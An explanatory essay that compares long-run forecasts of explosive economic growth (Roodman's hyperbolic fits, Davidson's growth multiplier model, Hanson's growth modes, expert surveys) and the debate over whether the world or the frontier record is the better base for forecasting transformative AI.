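The economy doubles six times as its growth rate rises from 3% to about 30%, and the first doubling takes more than a third of the total time. An economy that starts at 7% has in effect already completed the first two doublings. Starting at 3% instead of 7% adds about 35 years, so most of Davidson's 40-year delay comes from using the actual growth rate.

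Starting from 3% growth, the formula always puts the explosion 61 years away, so the predicted date moves one year later for every year that growth stays at 3%. The date is 2080 if the count starts in 2019 and 2087 if it starts in 2026. A forecaster who uses this method should therefore treat each decade without acceleration as evidence against B, as well as a reason to move the date.

That evidence is already considerable. Between 1973 and 2019 output rose 4.6-fold. With B at 0.55, the growth rate should have risen 2.3-fold, but it fell by about a third. The growth multiplier model corrects the starting point, but it still assumes that growth will rise with output as it did over the long run. Its date is best read as a conditional forecast that explosive growth would come in the 2080s if the old link between output and growth returned now at its old strength.

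### What an infinite date can mean

Roodman discusses three things his equation leaves out that would matter long before output became infinite. One is that real investment happens in finite steps, so output would become enormous but never infinite. Another is that people would change how much they save and invest once growth became extraordinary, whereas the model holds those rates constant.

The model also leaves out nature, so Roodman simulated an economy with several inputs in which production uses up natural resources. Output accelerates as before, but as the explosion approaches, the resource stock collapses and output falls to zero. An accelerating economy therefore need not end in abundance, and Roodman takes the infinities as a sign that the human project is unstable. He considers AI the most plausible cause of a great increase in output, and the downside risks he lists are pandemics,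 nuclear winter and a collapse caused by AI.

### History as a sequence of steady stretches

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, working paper revised in 2000) starts from the observation that historians usually describe growth within a single period as having a constant rate. Hanson models the world economy as staying in one growth mode, a long period of exponential growth, for many doublings and then moving to a much faster one.

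His simplest model adds several exponential curves together. Each curve starts small and grows faster than the one before, so it is negligible for a long time and then makes up most of the total. He fitted the sum to 54 estimates of world output since two million BCE, mostly De Long's. A sum of four curves had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best single super-exponential curve, which reached infinity in 2004.

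One of the four curves has no obvious meaning and seems to serve only to smooth the path from farming to industry. Hanson therefore tried another way of combining an old mode x with a new mode y:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. The switch is sudden when a is large, as when farmers displaced hunters from the land, and slow when a is near zero, as when farming and industry helped each other grow. He estimates a at 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. This blended version needs only three modes, and its average error is 1.7%.

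| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Became the largest | Doubling time, blended | Became the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The comparison of errors somewhat favors the modes because both versions have eight adjustable parameters, while a super-exponential curve has three. Extra parameters always reduce the error. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an online discussion of a paper by Ben Garfinkel, complains that this literature, including Hanson's work, rarely settles how to measure quality of fit.

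### Dating the next mode

To forecast, Hanson assumes that the modes are similar in how many times output doubles before the next mode arrives and in how much faster the next mode is. Each past mode then supplies one sample of each quantity. He adds the growth of animal brains over the past 550 million years as an earlier mode, with about 16 doublings. The date when the industrial mode ends depends on whether it lasts for as many doublings as farming or as hunting.

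| Version | Dates based on earlier economic modes | Date based on animal brains | Doubling time of the next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 | 18 days, 5 weeks, 1 year or 4 years |
| Blended, counting doublings of total output | 1976, 1996 | 2072 | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
| Blended, counting doublings of the leading mode alone | 2067, 2075 | 2120 | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |

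Three of the ten dates had passed before Hanson made the estimates, and four of the other seven fall between 2066 and 2075. That cluster is weaker evidence than it looks, because every row reuses the same few past modes. Hanson's conclusion also varies a little between versions. In the abstract of the December 2000 revision of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000), he writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time in days. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he expects a change within a century or so to an economy that doubles every month or faster.

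Nearly all of these speeds far exceed Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year. An economy that doubles every year grows by 100%, and one that doubles every two weeks would grow more than 60 million-fold in a year. Only the slowest estimate, a doubling every four years, falls below the threshold, at 19% a year.

Hanson based the extreme speeds on his estimate in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, an essay from 2004 or earlier, that each growth mode was 150 to 300 times as fast as the one before. For industry, that figure depends on the blended version's doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never reached. In Roodman's data, output took 19 years to double after 2000. At that rate, industry is only about 48 times as fast as farming, and the pattern of similar jumps largely disappears.

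The blended version also forecast too much growth after 2000. Its estimates imply that growth would rise from about 5% in 2000 to 5.5% in 2020, so output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. It grew 2.0-fold. De Long's figures include an extra allowance for better and more varied goods, and a similar allowance after 2000 would raise the actual figure to about 2.3, still below the forecast. Growth also showed no sign of the predicted rise.

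Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to data up to 1900. The simple sum forecast 35-fold growth in output over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in his series. The blended version forecast only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the switch to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time barely changed when he added the later data. He concluded that the model estimates growth rates better than dates, although data since 2000 cast doubt on its growth rate for industry as well.

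### What steady growth says about each model

Roodman points out that if the modes keep coming, each faster than the last and each lasting a similar number of doublings, output also reaches infinity in finite time. The two models are therefore similar over the very long run, but they differ on what the decades before an explosion look like. A commenter in the online discussion *Phase transitions and AGI* accepts that farming was a distinct jump but thinks the shift to industry fits continuous acceleration equally well, since European incomes had been rising for centuries beforehand and no single cause explains the shift.

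The lack of acceleration since 1973 counts against an early date in Roodman's model. In Hanson's, steady growth is normal within a growth mode and is little evidence of when the mode will end. In his example, a new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041. It raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041, for example from 4% to 4.24%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

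This makes Hanson's model harder to refute with recent data, but also less informative about timing. Its dates come from counting how many times the economy doubled in each of three or four past growth modes, and growth statistics for the 2020s could not confirm or rule out a jump in the 2030s.

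## What dates does the frontier record imply, and how much depends on the start year?

If income per person keeps growing by 2% a year, it will never grow by 30% a year, so the frontier record gives no date for explosive growth. Conventional forecasts put average growth to 2100 within a point or two of 2% and leave almost no chance of anything near 30%. Roodman's curve through the world record reaches infinity in 2047. The two records differ in measure, place and period, and the period accounts for most of the gap. When Davidson removed the oldest data from the world record, the projected date of explosive growth moved from the 2040s to the 2200s.

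### A constant rate has no date

The time left until a fitted curve reaches infinity is roughly 1 / (B × g), where g is the present growth rate and B is the scale exponent. When growth is steady, B is zero and the formula gives no date.

The American data do not establish that B is exactly zero. In Jones's figures, income per person grew by 1.81% a year in 1880–1929 and by 1.91% in 1950–87, and it roughly tripled between the midpoints of the two periods. Taken literally, these averages give a B of about 0.05, which puts the explosion about 1,100 years away. The data are also consistent with a rise of 0.3 percentage points, which would give a B of about 0.13 and an explosion in about 350 years. B could just as well be slightly below zero, in which case growth would slowly fade.

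For models in which growth stays steady only if a parameter has an exact value, Davidson also concludes that the data are consistent with both an eventual explosion and an eventual plateau. But with deviations from that value as small as those the data allow, either would take centuries.

### How much uncertainty economists allow

Forecasts of growth to 2100 matter especially in climate research, because emissions depend on how rich the world becomes. In slides for a planned survey, Christensen (2015) argued that simulations from historical data may not be informative enough, and that experts could add to them, because the processes behind productivity growth change over time and the data cover a short period and contain errors. *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compared a survey of experts with a statistical forecast. Both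 methods gave substantially more uncertainty about growth to 2100 than climate studies had assumed.

In the survey Davidson describes, a panel of peers nominated the economists who took part. Each participant estimated the average yearly growth of world income per person to 2100, giving a median and the 10th, 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles. The researchers averaged the answers for each percentile, leaving out the most extreme ones, and fitted a normal distribution to the averages, with a mean of 2.06% a year and a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points.

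The 10th percentile of the combined forecast is 0.6% a year and the 90th is about 3.5%. If growth follows the 10th percentile from 2026, the average person in 2100 will be about 1.6 times as rich as today, compared with 4.5 times at the mean rate and 12.5 times at the 90th percentile. These differences matter a lot for climate planning, but all of these outcomes are far from explosive growth. Uncertainty about population adds much less to the spread in total output than uncertainty about income per person does.

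Statistical forecasts give a similar range. Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson published a model in 2022, which Davidson describes from its 2019 version. They fitted it to income per person in many countries at once, so that it could represent groups of countries moving together and poorer countries approaching the frontier. They used the rich OECD countries as the frontier. The method filters out booms and slumps and extends the slower movements. Christensen and colleagues applied a simpler version to world income per person since 1900. Both methods forecast average growth of about 2% a year to 2100, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

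A third method calculates output from projected labour, capital and technology. It usually gives single figures instead of probabilities, and the forecasts Davidson found put growth in income per person between 1% and 3% a year. Most of them assume that frontier technology grows at a constant rate, which rules out explosive growth.

### Why these forecasts rule out 30% growth

The statistical models reach a similar result through a different assumption. In simplified form, they treat growth as

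growth in year t = μ + u_t

where μ is a constant and u_t is a departure from it, which can last for years but averages out to zero in the long run. Growth of 30% could then become normal only if μ were very high and the departures had happened to cancel it throughout the twentieth century. Davidson calculates that 30% lies more than 25 standard deviations above the mean. He adds that a model of this kind would find a constant long-run rate even in data that clearly accelerated, because it has no way to represent anything else.

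A model with a constant long-run average growth rate is reasonable only for a period in which growth was already steady, such as the years since 1900. Gross world product (GWP) grew by an average of 0.09% a year between 10,000 BCE and 2019, so fitting such a model to the whole record would have growth drifting back towards a rate the world exceeded centuries ago. Nearly all the forecasts Davidson reviewed use data from 1900 or later, and many start in 1950.

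Davidson suggests adding a parameter that would let the growth rate rise or fall. He suspects that such a model, fitted to data since 1900, would give explosive growth a small probability, though a larger one than the present models do. That seems right, given how close to zero B must be in the American data.

The near-zero probability for the survey comes from the shape of the bell curve, whose tails shrink extremely fast. The experts gave no figures beyond their 10th and 90th percentiles, so their answers are weak evidence about the tails. The table compares the fitted bell curve with a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve with fatter tails. The two agree at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and differ by less than a tenth of a point at the 25th and 75th.

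| Average growth of income per person to 2100 | Chance of exceeding it, bell curve | Chance of exceeding it, fatter tails |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 6% |
| 5.1% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 10% | 1 in 1.5 trillion | 1 in 700 |
| 30% | 1 in 10^137 | 1 in 29,000 |

The survey gives little basis for choosing between these two curves, but they imply very different probabilities of extreme growth. The bell curve's tiny probabilities are therefore almost no evidence of what the experts believed.

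The last row is also the wrong test, because explosive growth need not last all century. Income that grew by 30% a year from 2018 to 2100 would multiply about two billion times. Suppose income grows by 2% a year until 2090 and by 30% a year for the next ten years, the shortest period that Davidson counts when he estimates probabilities. The average from 2018 to 2100 would be 5.1%. The bell curve gives a 0.4% chance of an average at least that high, and the curve with fatter tails gives 2%.

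Davidson points out several other limits of the survey. The organisers showed participants growth rates for 1900–2000 and asked a warm-up question about recent American growth, but gave them no information about the longer acceleration or about technologies that might restart it. They also did not ask about outcomes that participants thought less than 10% likely. No participant's 90th percentile for growth was above 6% by one of Davidson's readings of the results, or 5% by another. A participant could have given explosive growth a 9% chance without the answers showing it, although Davidson thinks this unlikely.

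People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow when estimating uncertain quantities. The organisers warned participants about this and gave them three practice questions, but such corrections rarely work fully. Participants rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant having studied the subject without specialising in it.

Davidson still considers the survey the most compelling evidence from conventional forecasting against explosive growth, because experts can allow for a change that no statistical model includes. The survey is good evidence that few economists expected explosive growth, but it cannot show whether they thought the chance was one in twenty or one in a million.

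### The same curve fitted to other series

Roodman also fitted his super-exponential model to world population, GWP per person, and income per person in France, his stand-in for the frontier. All three series start in 10,000 BCE, as in his preferred fit, so the measure or the place changes while the long period stays the same.

The table gives his estimates, with each explosion date counted from the known value in 2019. The growth rates and the last column are calculated from his estimates and data. The last column uses the formula 1 / (B × g), where g is actual growth in 2010–19 rather than the curve's rate.

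| Series | B | Growth on the curve in 2019, % a year | Actual growth 2010–19, % a year | Median explosion date | Standard error, years | Date from actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWP | 0.55 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2047 | 8 | 2071 |
| World population | 0.56 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2175 | 48 | 2175 |
| GWP per person | 1.70 | 7.7 | 2.4 | 2028 | 5 | 2044 |
| French income per person | 0.95 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2065 | 43 | 2148 |

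Population has almost the same B as GWP, but its date is 128 years later because it is growing more slowly. On the fitted curves, population now grows by 1.2% a year and GWP by 7.1%, so population needs nearly six times as long to reach its date. Roodman attributes the late date to the fall in fertility around the world.

The population curve matches present growth partly by coincidence. Actual population growth was well above the curve in the 1960s and has been falling since, while growth on the curve keeps rising. If population followed the curve from now on, it would reach about 32 billion in 2100, three times the UN's medium projection. The 2175 date therefore depends on a reversal in fertility that demographers do not expect, and it is better read as an extrapolation of the old population trend than as a forecast.

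### Why income per person fits badly

Roodman warns that his model suits income per person less well than total output. People can invest output in machines, schools or children, and so produce more output later. Income per person is output divided by population, and isn't itself invested. Its growth depends on how fast output grows relative to population, so a one-variable equation leaves out half the process.

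Such a curve also fits the history of income poorly. In Roodman's data, average world income rose from $400 in 10,000 BCE to $712 in 1820, then grew nearly 14-fold in two centuries. To stay almost flat for so long and then rise so fast, the curve needs a very high B. With B at 1.7, the growth rate more than triples each time income doubles. Even so, the curve's growth rate is too low for the nineteenth century (0.07% a year at an income of $712, compared with an actual 0.43% in 1820–70) and too high for 2019 (7.7%, compared with about 2.4%).

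French income has a similar history. It was practically the same in 1820 as in 1400, then rose about 21-fold by 2019. For both income series, a simulated economy that starts in 10,000 BCE typically explodes before 6600 BCE, when the real economy had barely changed. Roodman's dates look plausible only because he restarts the model from actual income in 2019.

The oldest income figures are also partly assumptions. Besides the assumed $400 at the start, Roodman fills most gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. His French series borrows the world figures for 10,000 and 5000 BCE, and French data become good only around 1280, when wage and price records begin. Fitting the curve to these series therefore tests it partly against Roodman's own assumptions.

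The statistical checks are less clear than the simulations. World income per person fails the test of whether actual values fall evenly across the predicted range. French income passes it, but with only 21 observations a failure would be hard to detect. The evidence against constant growth is also much weaker in the French data than in the other series (p = 0.016, compared with less than 0.001).

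The 2028 date for world income per person should get almost no weight. Three years before an explosion, a curve with a B of 1.7 grows by about 20% a year, and world income was growing much more slowly than that in 2025. The French date of 2065 is more useful, but its standard error alone gives a range from the early 2020s to after 2100. The date also depends on a present growth rate of about 3%, which France has not come close to recently. Starting from France's actual growth rate moves the date to the 2140s.

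### Dropping the older data

Moving the start of the data to 1800 delays the date more than any of these changes of measure or place does. Davidson refitted Roodman's model and his own growth multiplier model, which starts from the actual growth rate, to GWP data with seven different starting points. Each date is the first year in which GWP grows by more than 30%.

| Data begin in | Median date, Roodman's model | Median date, growth multiplier model | Date with a 10% chance, growth multiplier model |
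|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2093 | 2036 |
| 2000 BCE | 2046 | 2090 | 2035 |
| 1 CE | 2051 | 2092 | 2038 |
| 1000 | 2091 | 2082 | 2037 |
| 1300 | 2098 | 2089 | 2037 |
| 1600 | 2171 | 2117 | 2043 |
| 1800 | 2213 | 2302 | 2059 |

In both models, the chance of explosive growth by 2100 is above half only if the data start in 1300 or earlier. Davidson warns that Roodman's model fits badly to data that start in 1300, 1600 or 1800, and that small changes in the data or method could move the dates it predicts from them by decades. Data that start in 1300 give a median of 2098, so a small change could move the threshold start year to 1000.

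Later start years give later dates because they leave out the long stretch of very slow growth. A rough calculation of B from the two ends of the series shows the effect. From 10,000–5000 BCE, the first interval in the data, to 2010–19, the growth rate rose about 750-fold and output about 35,000-fold, which implies a B of 0.63. From the eleventh century to 2010–19, the growth rate rose 11-fold and output about 450-fold, so B is 0.40. From 1820–70, they rose about 4-fold and 69-fold, so B is 0.34. Each later start also gives more weight to the slowdown since the 1960s, which is how Davidson explains the later dates.

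This also explains why the median date from Roodman's model jumps by 40 years between a series that starts in 1 CE and one that starts in 1000. Output barely grew for most of the first millennium, so a series that includes those years contains a large later acceleration. Growth in the eleventh century was fast for the time, although some of it comes from Roodman's interpolated incomes. So the way historians estimate medieval output can shift a forecast for this century by decades.

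The start year affects the growth multiplier model much less, until the data start in 1600, because the model already starts from growth of about 3% and gives older data less weight. In each step of a simulation, the model picks a past change in the growth rate at random, applies it to the current rate, and adds it to the list of past changes. A run of slow growth therefore makes further slow growth more likely. A few large increases in a row can bring an early explosion, which is why the 10% date stays in the 2030s for every start up to 1300. For every start, there is at least a 10% chance that growth never explodes.

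Davidson also tried keeping all the data but giving older observations less weight. His preferred discount multiplies an observation's weight by 0.9 for each halving of output going back in time. An observation from 1820 then counts for 53% as much as one from 2000, and one from 3000 BCE for 23%. The median date is 2084 without a discount and 2093 with this one. It is 2130 with a factor of 0.8 and 2274 with a factor of 0.7, which leaves 1820 with 5% of the weight. Davidson considers factors of 0.8 or less unreasonable for forecasts this long because they rely almost entirely on the last 50 years.

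The discounted dates also depend on the choice of period length. Davidson divides history into periods in which output grows 1.6-fold, and the 0.7 discount then gives 2274. If output doubles in each period instead, the same discount gives 2105. Only the direction of the discount's effect is reliable, not the specific date of 2274.

### When each record stopped accelerating

These refits all use world output. For the frontier, Davidson judged by eye from charts of the United States, England and France, without fitting a model. He concluded that frontier income clearly accelerates in data starting in 1700 and still does in data starting in 1800, but hardly accelerates in data starting in 1900.

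Whether growth at the frontier accelerates in data starting in 1800 depends on the country and the measure. Growth in American income per person sped up during the nineteenth century and then stayed constant. Growth in total English output accelerates in data starting in 1300 or 1700. Since 1800 it looks close to constant, although it was faster after the First World War than before it.

Davidson compares how long growth has gone without accelerating in each record. World growth has not accelerated since about 1970, and output rose 5.4-fold in that time. Frontier growth has not accelerated for about 120 years, during which output or income rose 10- to 15-fold. He puts the frontier's departure from the accelerating trend at two to three times the world's, whether measured in years or by the rise in output or income.

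The acceleration of world growth has paused before and then resumed. World output rose only 1.7-fold between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, and it did not grow at all between 1200 and 1400. The present pause is shorter in years, but output has grown much more during it. Davidson takes this as weak evidence that the pause has a systematic cause, because bad luck would be unlikely to last through more than two doublings of output. Doublings are a more relevant measure than years here because growth in Roodman's model depends on output.

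The mismatch is larger at the frontier. American income per person rose 14-fold between 1870 and 2016. With the world record's B of 0.55, that rise should have multiplied the growth rate by more than four, from 1.8% to over 7%, but the rate didn't change. Research spending also rose, which makes the steady rate even more surprising. Davidson reports that every French observation after 1870 was below the median that Roodman's model predicted.

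The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Roodman built the model for the whole world and ideas cross borders. World output could accelerate smoothly while the frontier advanced in spurts, with catch-up growth filling the gaps. But catch-up growth would then have to offset the frontier's irregularity almost exactly, which Davidson calls a surprising coincidence. He concludes that anyone who accepts this explanation should trust the model's precise dates less, since the next spurt might be a long way off or never come.

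### Changing one thing at a time

The next table gives the dates for each series. Roodman's dates are the years in which the fitted curve reaches infinity, while those from Davidson's refits are the first years with growth above 30%. For the full GWP series, the 30% definition gives 2043 instead of 2047.

| Series | Data begin in | Implied date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US income per person | 1870 | none, growth stays near 2% | extrapolation |
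| French income per person | 10,000 BCE | 2065 | Roodman |
| GWP per person | 10,000 BCE | 2028 | Roodman |
| World population | 10,000 BCE | 2175 | Roodman |
| GWP | 10,000 BCE | 2047 | Roodman |
| GWP | 1000 | 2091 | Davidson |
| GWP | 1800 | 2213 | Davidson |
| GWP | 1950 | none, growth slows | Davidson |

The choice of place has a modest effect on the date. Over the long period, switching from world to French income per person delays it by 37 years, less than the standard error of the French estimate. Switching from GWP to GWP per person brings the date forward by 19 years. Switching to population delays it by 128 years, but population is only one part of GWP, and nobody proposes using it to forecast growth in output.

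Changing the period has the largest effect. Starting the GWP series in 1800 instead of 10,000 BCE delays the projected date of explosive growth by 170 years, and Davidson reports that models fitted to data from 1950 typically show growth slowing until output levels off. Income per person at the frontier follows the same pattern. French income since antiquity gives a date in the 2060s, while American income since 1870 gives none. This comparison also changes the country, because no American series reaches back to antiquity. But French data since 1870 would not give an early date either, because France grew by only 0.8% a year in 2010–19, compared with 1.4% in 1870–1913.

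The choice of measure and place matters more when the period is short. A forecaster in 1973 with data from 1870 onwards would have seen GWP growth rise from 2.1% a year before the First World War to 4.8% after 1950, while output grew about fivefold between the two periods. Those figures give a B of about 0.5 and an explosion around 2015. American income per person grew by 1.8% a year in 1870–1913 and by 1.9% in 1913–73, so it would have given no date.

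## Which record is the better base for a forecast?

The frontier record is the better guide to growth over the next decade or two, while the world record is better evidence that growth rates can change by a large factor. Neither can show when the next change will come. People who disagree about which record to use usually also disagree about why growth accelerated and then became steady, and several of their arguments depend on a particular explanation.

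### Arguments for the frontier record

Cotra defines transformative AI by growth in GWP, and the United States produces a little under a fifth of that. A forecaster could still think that the way the American economy absorbed earlier technologies is more relevant than the growth of world output in the Bronze Age, because American companies develop most of the leading AI systems and will probably be among the first to use them widely. If American output suddenly grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world continued at 3%, GWP would grow by about 8%. Because the American share would rise quickly, GWP growth would pass 25% after about 13 years even if no other country used the technology. An early start in one country could therefore delay explosive world growth by a decade or so, but it has no bearing on whether American growth will stay at 2%.

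A stronger argument is that population growth and catch-up by poorer countries supplied most of the twentieth-century rise in world growth, and both are running out. Only growth at the frontier can then last, so even a forecast of gross world product should extend the frontier record. This is a good reason not to extend the twentieth-century acceleration, but a weaker reason to expect steady 2% growth, because American growth has itself relied on temporary trends in education and research.

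The American data are also recent and good, while most of the ancient figures are guesses. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel reports that, as far as he can tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. However, the American growth rate has never risen several-fold and stayed there since 1870, so even perfect data from that period could not show how often such rises happen.

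Finally, growth stayed near 2% through technologies that transformed daily life. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, the economist Matt Clancy argued that electricity, the chemical industry and computers are all nearly invisible on a chart of American growth. Tamay Besiroglu, a research scientist, replied that none of them could fully replace a person, so none changed how fast the number of workers and inventors could grow. Clancy answered that technology has long been taking over mental work. For example, books replaced some face-to-face teaching, and electronic computers replaced the people who once did calculations by hand.

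Besiroglu and Clancy agree on the growth figures, and both are discussing AI that can do most or all human work. Besiroglu thinks there is about a 65% chance that such AI would raise growth at least tenfold for a decade or more, while Clancy puts the chance at 10–20%. The record of steady growth can't settle the question, because they disagree about why growth was steady.

### Arguments for the world record

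Frontier countries use ideas from everywhere, so no single country is a closed system. Roodman writes in his essay for Open Philanthropy that new ideas can spread quickly and that a larger world economy has more capacity to innovate. If so, the world is the natural unit for studying how fast people find ideas.

The world is a less natural unit for studying how much people produce with ideas. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay critical of forecasts of explosive growth, points out that migrants from poor countries close 40% or more of the wage gap with Americans as soon as they arrive. They bring the same skills they had at home, so much of the gain must come from the technology and institutions of the new country. The ability to use ideas does not travel freely between countries, even if the ideas do. Choosing the world as the unit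 also means including the past fifty years or so, when its growth has not accelerated.

The length of the record also matters, because a forecaster estimating how often growth changes regime needs a record that includes some changes. The frontier record since 1870 has none of the right size. The world record has perhaps two, farming and industry, and the rate they imply depends on how one measures time. In the same discussion, Christiano argues for giving each doubling of output a significant chance of bringing an acceleration, because change has tended to come faster when the economy was growing faster.

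The table shows how much this matters, assuming that changes on the scale of farming or industry arrive at random, at the average rate since 10,000 BCE, and that output grows by 3% a year until 2100.

| Way of counting | Length of the record | Average gap between changes | Time left until 2100 | Chance of another change by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 12,000 years | 6,000 years | 74 years | about 1% |
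| Doublings of world output | 16 doublings | 8 doublings | 3 doublings | about one in three |

If growth averages 2% instead, output doubles only about twice by 2100 and the lower figure falls to about a quarter. Either way, a century and a half without a change at the frontier would be unremarkable. The window argument is therefore sound, but it leaves a forecaster with a range from 1% to a third. Counting in doublings seems more reasonable, since a society that doubles its output every 23 years has more opportunities to change than one that takes a thousand years. But it assumes that larger and richer economies change faster, which is part of what the record of world growth is supposed to prove.

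### Ratios and percentage points

Defenders of the world growth record also point out that growth has risen above its past range before. Growth of 0.3% a year around 1400 was faster than any before it, and so was growth of 3% in the twentieth century. Davidson concludes that a forecaster who always ruled out unprecedented growth would have been wrong repeatedly.

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University who reviewed Davidson's report, objected to this argument's use of ratios to measure changes in growth. Growth that rises from 0.3% to 3% has risen tenfold, which seems to make another tenfold rise, to 30%, possible. But if growth in some earlier period was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the rise was infinite. The same history could then support a forecast of 300%, or any other number. The rise in percentage points hardly depends on the ancient data,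 because growth rose from near zero to about 3%. Measured this way, there is a historical precedent for adding three points to today's growth rate, but not for adding the 27 needed to reach 30%.

Davidson accepted that the ratio is sensitive and said he would rely on it less. He then imagined an economist in 1600 who reasons as Benjamin Jones does and turns out to be wrong. This economist argues that growth has so far risen by only about 0.3 percentage points, so a rise of 3 points is unheard of and would require output to double within 25 years. Davidson also suggested counting only growth rates sustained for several doublings of output, so that no one could choose an arbitrarily low starting figure.

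The example shows that percentage points are not a safe upper limit, but it places the economist shortly before the largest acceleration on record. Someone who used the same reasoning in 3000 BCE or 500 CE would have been right for many centuries. So the precedent is a good reply to anyone who calls 30% growth impossible, but it doesn't make 30% growth likely in any given century.

### One slow change or a long acceleration

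All these arguments depend on world growth having accelerated over thousands of years, and Garfinkel doubts that it did. He examined what he calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, that from the start of farming until the twentieth century the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy (a scale exponent B of 1 in Roodman's equation). He found very little support for it. He is confident that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks that a single slow change between about 1500 and 1900 fits the evidence at least as well as a smooth acceleration.

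When Garfinkel fitted the equation to world population figures up to 1700, he got a B between about −0.2 and 0.5. This interval includes zero, which means steady exponential growth. Kremer's value of 1 is far outside it, and Roodman's estimate of 0.56 for population is just above it. Garfinkel gives the result little weight because the figures are so poor. He also looked at archaeological series that use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a measure of population. In these, growth surged in different regions at different times, usually when intensive farming began there. This pattern looks more like separate jumps than a gradual rise. He thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that these series are nearly useless for this purpose.

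His other reason is that foraging, farming and industrial societies seem to grow in different ways. Foragers who move around cannot accumulate much capital, while farmers can clear land and keep draft animals. Garfinkel summarises the economic historian Robert Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution, in which expanding trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Research then kept growth going, and the change spread to other countries. Garfinkel adds that potatoes and maize from the Americas probably caused much of the population growth after 1500. If so, part of what looks like smooth acceleration came from a one-time event.

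Christiano agreed that the figures for the first 1,500 years CE are very unreliable and showed how much depends on them. If population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate would imply about 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and population only doubled by 1500, the same rate implies about 100-fold growth over the earlier period. The usual estimates put that growth at about 40-fold, and a larger population in the year 1 would raise that figure too. A 50% error in the estimate for the year 1 could therefore remove most of the acceleration between the two periods.

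Christiano did not think this helped Garfinkel much. He argued that without the bad data, forecasters return to their earlier beliefs, and he finds continuous acceleration with random shocks simpler than a series of separate growth modes, which needs more parameters. He also accused Garfinkel of relying on historians' sense that the Industrial Revolution was a distinct event while dismissing their numbers. Garfinkel replied that growth rates differ enormously between countries today for reasons unrelated to population, and that growth can surge when a country removes an obstacle such as bad political institutions, so something similar could have happened to the whole world. He called the two accounts comparably plausible and was not very confident in either.

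### Roodman's replies

Roodman made several points in the same discussion.

- **The value of B.** Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, but any B above zero makes growth accelerate until output reaches infinity. Evidence against 1 is therefore not evidence against an explosion. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero matters more.
- **The meaning of a good fit.** If a model includes an error term and assumes nothing about the errors, any curve fits any data, because the errors make up the difference. A useful model has to specify how large the errors should be and whether one error helps predict the next. Garfinkel accepted this as well. With perfect data, he said, he would want a B not significantly below 0.5 for the years from 5000 BCE to 1700.
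- **Separate jumps.** Roodman thinks it quite plausible that growth accelerated in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past. But he knows of no simple theory that produces them. In Hanson's sum of exponential curves, taken literally, the seeds of every later economic revolution were already present at the start and merely took time to become visible.

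Garfinkel's objection to Kremer's theory is harder to answer. If growth is faster now mainly because more people are looking for ideas, and ideas get harder to find, then a world with today's population but the technology of 10,000 BCE should soon grow much faster than ours. It is difficult to believe that billions of hunter-gatherers would achieve this. Roodman replied that economists already count institutions and culture as technology, and that more people means more societies trying different arrangements and copying what works. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any cause of growth can then count as technology.

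After this exchange, the smooth curve remains one possible reading of poor data. A commenter on Davidson's plain-language summary, who had written a master's thesis on Kremer's paper and worked with Garfinkel, largely sided with Garfinkel. Roodman's statistical objections are right, but they don't make up for the missing evidence about growth before 1500, so a date as exact as 2047 deserves little trust.

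### If the smooth curve is wrong

Holden Karnofsky, who prompted Davidson's research, writes in his Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth* that he thinks the data fit accelerating growth reasonably well, though ambiguously. If better data ruled out acceleration, Roodman's projection would lose its basis, and Karnofsky would instead use Hanson's sequence of growth modes. That sequence also implies a dramatic acceleration, probably this century or perhaps a little later. Even if a new mode doubled output only every two years and lasted for twenty doublings, it would be over in forty years.

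Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that economic models in which machines do all the work predict explosive growth whatever happened in ancient history. The overall case would therefore be only somewhat weaker if past growth had not followed a smooth curve. He also uses the record to answer people who demand very strong evidence for transformative AI because it would break a pattern of constant growth. That answer requires only that growth has changed greatly before, whether gradually or in jumps.

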